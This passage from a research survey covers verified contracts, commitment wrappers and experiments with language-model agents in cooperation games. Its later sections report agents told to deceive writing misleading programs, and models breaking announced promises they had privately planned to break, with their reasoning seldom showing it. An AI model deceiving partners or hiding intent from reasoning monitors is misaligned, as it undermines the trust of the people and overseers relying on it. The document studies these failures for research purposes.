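No proof checker can establish that a real company or hotel will behave as the model assumes. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), David, Guarnieri and Gervais describe a related system with a more limited contract language. They likewise note that Lean confirms that their theorems follow from the definitions, but that applying the theorems to a working system takes further assumptions.

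#### The expert and the wording

The expert resembles ERC-8183's evaluator, but it only rates hotels and doesn't decide whether the agency gets paid. Because its verdict is treated as correct, a hotel that writes its description to impress the model can pass without being good. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the expert on borderline and deliberately misleading examples, fixing what evidence it sees, and limiting repeated requests. They haven't tested how well these measures work.

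A contract can also leave out an obvious requirement. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine one that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. Their own travel contract has a similar gap. Its formal goal requires only a room on each of three nights, so three rooms in three different cities would satisfy it.

They propose *formalizer agents* that would draft the clauses, explain them in plain language and look for absurd outcomes the draft allows. Someone would still have to consider how the agreement affects people outside it, because the Airlock enforces a harmful contract as reliably as a useful one.

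### A verified handshake for Stag Hunts

Ondras, in *Lean-Verified Handshake* (2026), also leaves the agents' code unread, but for a different kind of game. A Stag Hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose Alder and Birch each decide whether to convert their records to a shared format, which is useful only if both do it:

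| | Birch converts | Birch doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder converts** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Alder doesn't** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a firm that expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too. Both firms converting and neither converting are both Nash equilibria. If Alder thinks Birch is equally likely to convert or not, Alder gets 2 on average by converting and 3 by not converting, so game theorists call defection *risk-dominant*. Alder should convert only if it thinks Birch is more than three-quarters likely to convert.

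Ondras adds a *wrapper*, a layer of verified code. Each agent submits a binding statement to it that the agent will cooperate or defect. Suppose a wrapper makes both firms convert if both state that they will cooperate, and otherwise makes neither convert. If Birch states that it will cooperate, Alder gets 4 by doing the same and 3 by refusing. If Birch refuses, Alder gets 3 either way, so Alder never loses by offering to cooperate.

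Ondras proves in Lean that stating "cooperate" is never worse and sometimes better in any two-player game with the Stag Hunt's order of payoffs, and in a class of such games with more players. Mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium where no player can be made better off without making another worse off.

The proof relies on an outside source that reports the agents' intentions truthfully. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes code that makes this an explicit condition, called TrustedOracle. The code includes one source that meets the condition and one that doesn't, which shows that the condition isn't automatically true. An automatic test checks which axioms each of the 56 definitions and theorems depends on, so nobody can add an assumption unnoticed.

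If the source falsely reports that Birch intends to cooperate, the theorem no longer protects Alder. Leskelä's doubts about reading an AI system's intentions therefore apply to this design, even though the condition is stated clearly. PC2 avoids those doubts by controlling what the agent can do.

The choice of game makes the problem less severe. If Birch falsely promised to convert its records and Alder believed it, Birch would get 3, but it would get 4 by keeping its word. In Alder and Birch's original Prisoner's Dilemma, which these theorems don't cover, a successful false promise would earn Birch 5 instead of 3.

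### Not yet tested in use

Both designs have machine-checked proofs, but neither has been shown to work in deployment. Ondras only sketches how secure hardware and digital identity credentials could supply truthful reports. Ciliberto and colleagues have published code for PC2, but their travel session is an illustration with simplified proofs, and they leave evaluation of practical use to later work.

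They want such an evaluation to measure whether contracts capture what people intended, whether agents find proofs in time, and whether the work gets done with acceptable overhead compared with other safeguards. It should also count rejected calls, since an Airlock that rejected everything would never break a contract.

Whether agents can find the proofs in time is the hardest of these to judge in advance. The travel contract needs only simple arithmetic and a few checks. But no general method can decide every statement that a contract might require an agent to prove, and even a proof that exists may take too long to find. Duclaux and colleagues showed that AI agents can write very long Lean proofs, but people designed the definitions and chose the statements to prove. The project also took about two months, much longer than an agent has to book a room before the price changes.

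PC2's current theorems also cover only one acting agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave subcontracts, and several agents acting on the same resources, to a second paper.

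## How language-model agents use these mechanisms in experiments

PC2 and Ondras's handshake are untested in use, but researchers have given language models simpler mechanisms in small games and recorded what the models did. In nearly all of these games the commitments are genuine, so the results show whether a model takes advantage of them, but much less about whether it would notice a false one.

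### Mediators and contracts that always work

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models several mechanisms for cooperating in the same dilemmas. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, which counted as two. They played each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player game about paying into a common pool, a game about investing in a partner's business, and a game about undercutting a competitor's price. The researchers also included a Stag Hunt to check the set-up. They told each model to maximise its own points and collected over 50,000 decisions.

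With no mechanism in place, the recent models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, often cooperated.

The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's record. A mediator acts for any player that delegates its move. Suppose a mediator's published rule is to cooperate for Alder and Birch if both delegate, and to defect for a firm that delegates alone. Delegating then gives Alder the same payoffs as handing over its move did in Dai's construction service, so Alder never does worse by delegating.

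A contract attaches a payment to each action and takes effect only if every player signs. If Alder and Birch sign a contract that makes a firm pay the other 3 if it defects, Alder gets 3 by cooperating, whatever Birch does. Alder gets 2 by defecting if Birch cooperates, and 1 if Birch also defects. In the experiment, the models wrote the mediators' rules and the contracts, then voted on which to use.

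On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Average, all models equally common | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

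Contracts did best on average, but the gains were uneven because contracts move points between players. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged only 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues think it was sometimes too generous.

#### What selection did

For the last column, the researchers simulated 1,000 steps in which models with above-average payoffs became more common. This calculation isn't possible for the reputation games. With no mechanism, selection removed the one model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed models that played badly, and cooperation became nearly universal. How well a model did could change as its mix of opponents changed. In the common-pool game with contracts, Qwen went from second best at the start to second worst at the end.

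This is encouraging for anyone who fears that competition will favour cheats, but selection was limited to six general-purpose models, none built to exploit a mediator or a contract. Tewolde and colleagues leave agents built to do this to later work.

#### Why contracts did better than reputations

Incentives alone don't explain the ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium if play is likely enough to continue, and their settings met that condition. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the models still had to reach the better equilibrium.

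Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what has changed and use that to make a good decision. With a contract, the agent can read the new payoffs directly, and with a mediator, it only has to decide whether to delegate. With a reputation, the agent has to interpret a history, use it to predict the partner's next move, and work out a response.

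Several results fit this explanation. Models cooperated less when they also saw the records of a partner's earlier partners, although that information should help them distinguish a cheat from a player who was punishing a cheat. In the reputation games, the models weighed uncertainty about the other players in 58% of their explanations, far more than under any other mechanism. They even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

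The Stag Hunt results fit the legibility explanation less well. Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve the game for GPT-4o and Qwen, so even an explicit payment scheme may be too complicated for a weaker model. The ranking may also depend on design details, since the models could vote for a good contract but had no way to agree on how to judge a record. Tewolde therefore treats legibility as one possible explanation, and the ranking as a comparison of particular designs.

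The vote mattered because the models didn't always write good agreements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. In the investment game, the figure was between 50% and 67% for every model except Claude, where it was 83%. One sound proposal was often enough, since the other agents could vote for it.

#### The assumption of perfect enforcement

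The researchers told the models as fact that the mediator would follow its published rule and that a signed contract was in force, so the models did not have to check who ran the mediator or whether anyone could change the contract. The scores of 0.70 and 0.80 measure what these agents gain from an arrangement that is certain to work, without subtracting the resources needed to make it certain.

The records in the reputation games were also true. In live registries, where an owner can buy a favourable review for a few cents, reputation would probably support even less cooperation than it did in the games.

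### Reading and writing programs

FairBot needs a formal proof to predict what another program will do, but a language model can predict this by reading the code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how accurate these predictions are.

The SPARC benchmark contains 239 programs that people wrote for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model reads a program and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers had removed the comments and the programs' descriptive names. When they also replaced every other name in the code with a meaningless string, it was right 84.2% of the time, so it was mostly following the logic rather than guessing from labels. Weaker models needed step-by-step reasoning. Mistral Small, for example, scored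 40.2% on the original programs without it and 79.7% with it. Programs that used random numbers were harder to predict.

An accuracy of 88% would be useful to Alder. If the model were equally likely to misjudge genuine and fake programs, and Alder cooperated only with programs the model approved, Alder would gain on average by trusting them once more than about 6% of all programs were genuine. But the people who wrote these programs weren't trying to fool a reader, so the model would probably do worse against cheats. The question was also easy, because a program that cooperates for ten rounds and defects in the eleventh counts as cooperative.

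#### Agents told to deceive

In a second experiment, the agents writing the programs did have a reason to mislead. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using the same payoffs as Alder and Birch. Each program received its opponent's code and then played ten rounds. Both agents could then read the program their opponent had just used and write a new one. Each pair did this ten times.

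The researchers gave each agent one of three goals. Self-interested agents tried only to maximise their score. Cooperative agents tried to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone. Deceptive agents were told to mislead their opponent when that would help, including through how their code looked or worked.

GPT-4o then classified the programs. Only the deceptive agents regularly wrote programs that seemed mainly intended to mislead, and they also made the most attempts to exploit weaknesses. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against whatever their opponent's last program had done. Deceptive and self-interested agents took only a moderate number of points from cooperative ones, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents.

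The programs analysed their opponents' code far less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs similar to tit for tat, which respond to what the opponent does and so don't need to analyse its code. This probably limited how much a misleading program could gain. Alder and Birch wouldn't have that protection in a single exchange, because there would be no later round in which to respond to a defection.

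The same agents played the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and each loses points when the other takes a coin of their own colour. Selection favoured the self-interested agents from any starting mix, and both the cooperative and the deceptive agents disappeared. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. Selection therefore doesn't reliably remove deception, and the outcome can depend on which type is common at the start.

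Every program in these games received its opponent's real code. A deceptive agent could write something misleading, as Birch did with its definition of "complete results", but it couldn't show its opponent FairBot and then run DefectBot. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that this perfect transparency may be unrealistic outside an experiment.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also relies on readable, genuine code. A language model rewrites one agent's program in response to the others' programs, using the resulting payoffs and automatic tests as feedback. The method solved several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, all settings where players have less to gain from misleading each other.

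### Similarity scores, meaningful and meaningless

Kundu and colleagues came closest to testing how models treat bad evidence. They told nine models that another agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to their own, then had them play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a similarity score, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

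Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, in some cases because it treated the other agent's choice as beyond its influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, and never cooperated at a score of 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score.

Most of the models that cooperated seem to have done so out of self-interest. In their explanations, they often treated the score as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice, much as in Kundu and colleagues' theory. When the researchers increased the benefits of cooperation enough to lower the theory's threshold from 50% to 20% or 10%, three of the five models they retested began to cooperate at much lower scores.

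#### Where the score came from

The researchers then gave five of the models a supposed method for calculating the score. In some versions, the score came from a relevant test, such as a set of decision problems that included the Prisoner's Dilemma. In others, it came from a questionnaire about everyday interests, with items such as driving a bus. In two control versions, an outside process had tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and the score measured how often the results matched. The researchers explained in the prompt that this process ignored anything the agents had said, and told the models to think hard about how important the test was.

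The source of the scores made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the coin and dice scores much as they did to the others, and GPT-5.4 mini kept defecting regardless of source. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified the random scores as meaningless, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a random score reached 100%. Kundu and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

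Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. When the prompt described the score as a percentage of difference instead of similarity, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%, and Claude stopped cooperating.

Models also overestimated how similar they were to one another. On a set of very hard academic questions, the five models often gave different answers, and similarity scores based on actual agreement led them to defect almost every time. When each model instead read another's answers and explanations and estimated the similarity itself, the estimates were much higher. With these scores, the average payoff was 1.62, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. The explanations helped raise the estimates, since models gave lower ones when they saw only the answers.

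An agent that cooperates because of a meaningless score is harmed if the other agent knows the score is meaningless and defects, but not if the other agent believes the score too.

These models could reason well about what a score implied, but most didn't first check whether the score was evidence of anything. That is a reason not to leave the checking to the model that makes the decision. Ordinary software can check a signature or attestation report by fixed rules, and could withhold any claim that fails from the model. The software couldn't judge whether a correctly signed score measures anything relevant, so a person or a more careful model would still have to decide that in advance. The study used mostly smaller models with little reasoning, and Kundu and colleagues expect future models may examine such scores more critically.

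### False and broken commitments

No published experiment appears to have given language-model agents a mix of genuine and counterfeit binding commitments and had them decide which to trust. None appears to have tested whether agents try to escape a commitment that binds them. The closest studies concern promises that nothing enforces.

In Shi and colleagues' ten-round study, groups of five agents made their own announcements and were free to ignore them. How often they broke them depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who worked least, but broke 61.9% in a game where one player had to make a sacrifice for the group. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6% in a game about avoiding a crowded bar. In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches were already in the agent's private plan, written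 before it announced anything.

Experience sometimes made the agents more honest. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, every Claude agent broke its announcement in the first round, but only 6% did in the second. Some broken announcements benefited the whole group, as when the Llama agents announced that they would order expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones.

Reading an agent's reasoning may give little warning that it will break a promise. In the one-shot companion study, Shi and colleagues had another model check the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises for signs that the agent knew it was breaking one. For most of the models tested, the reasoning usually didn't acknowledge it.

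*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a similar set-up in a game of production and attack. Twenty agents can announce whom they will attack next, but these announcements are also not binding. In some versions, the prompt tells the agents they may lie.

Tang and colleagues studied agents that made impossible promises, which are closer to a counterfeit, but didn't test whether a second agent would rely on those promises.

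Tewolde lists tests against deceptive and exploitative agents as ongoing work, and proposes that every cooperation mechanism come with a "mechanism card" recording what infrastructure it needs, what it guarantees and how it has failed in tests. A test of forged commitments would need to vary how common forgeries are and how much effort it takes to check for them, since the value of trusting a commitment depends on both.
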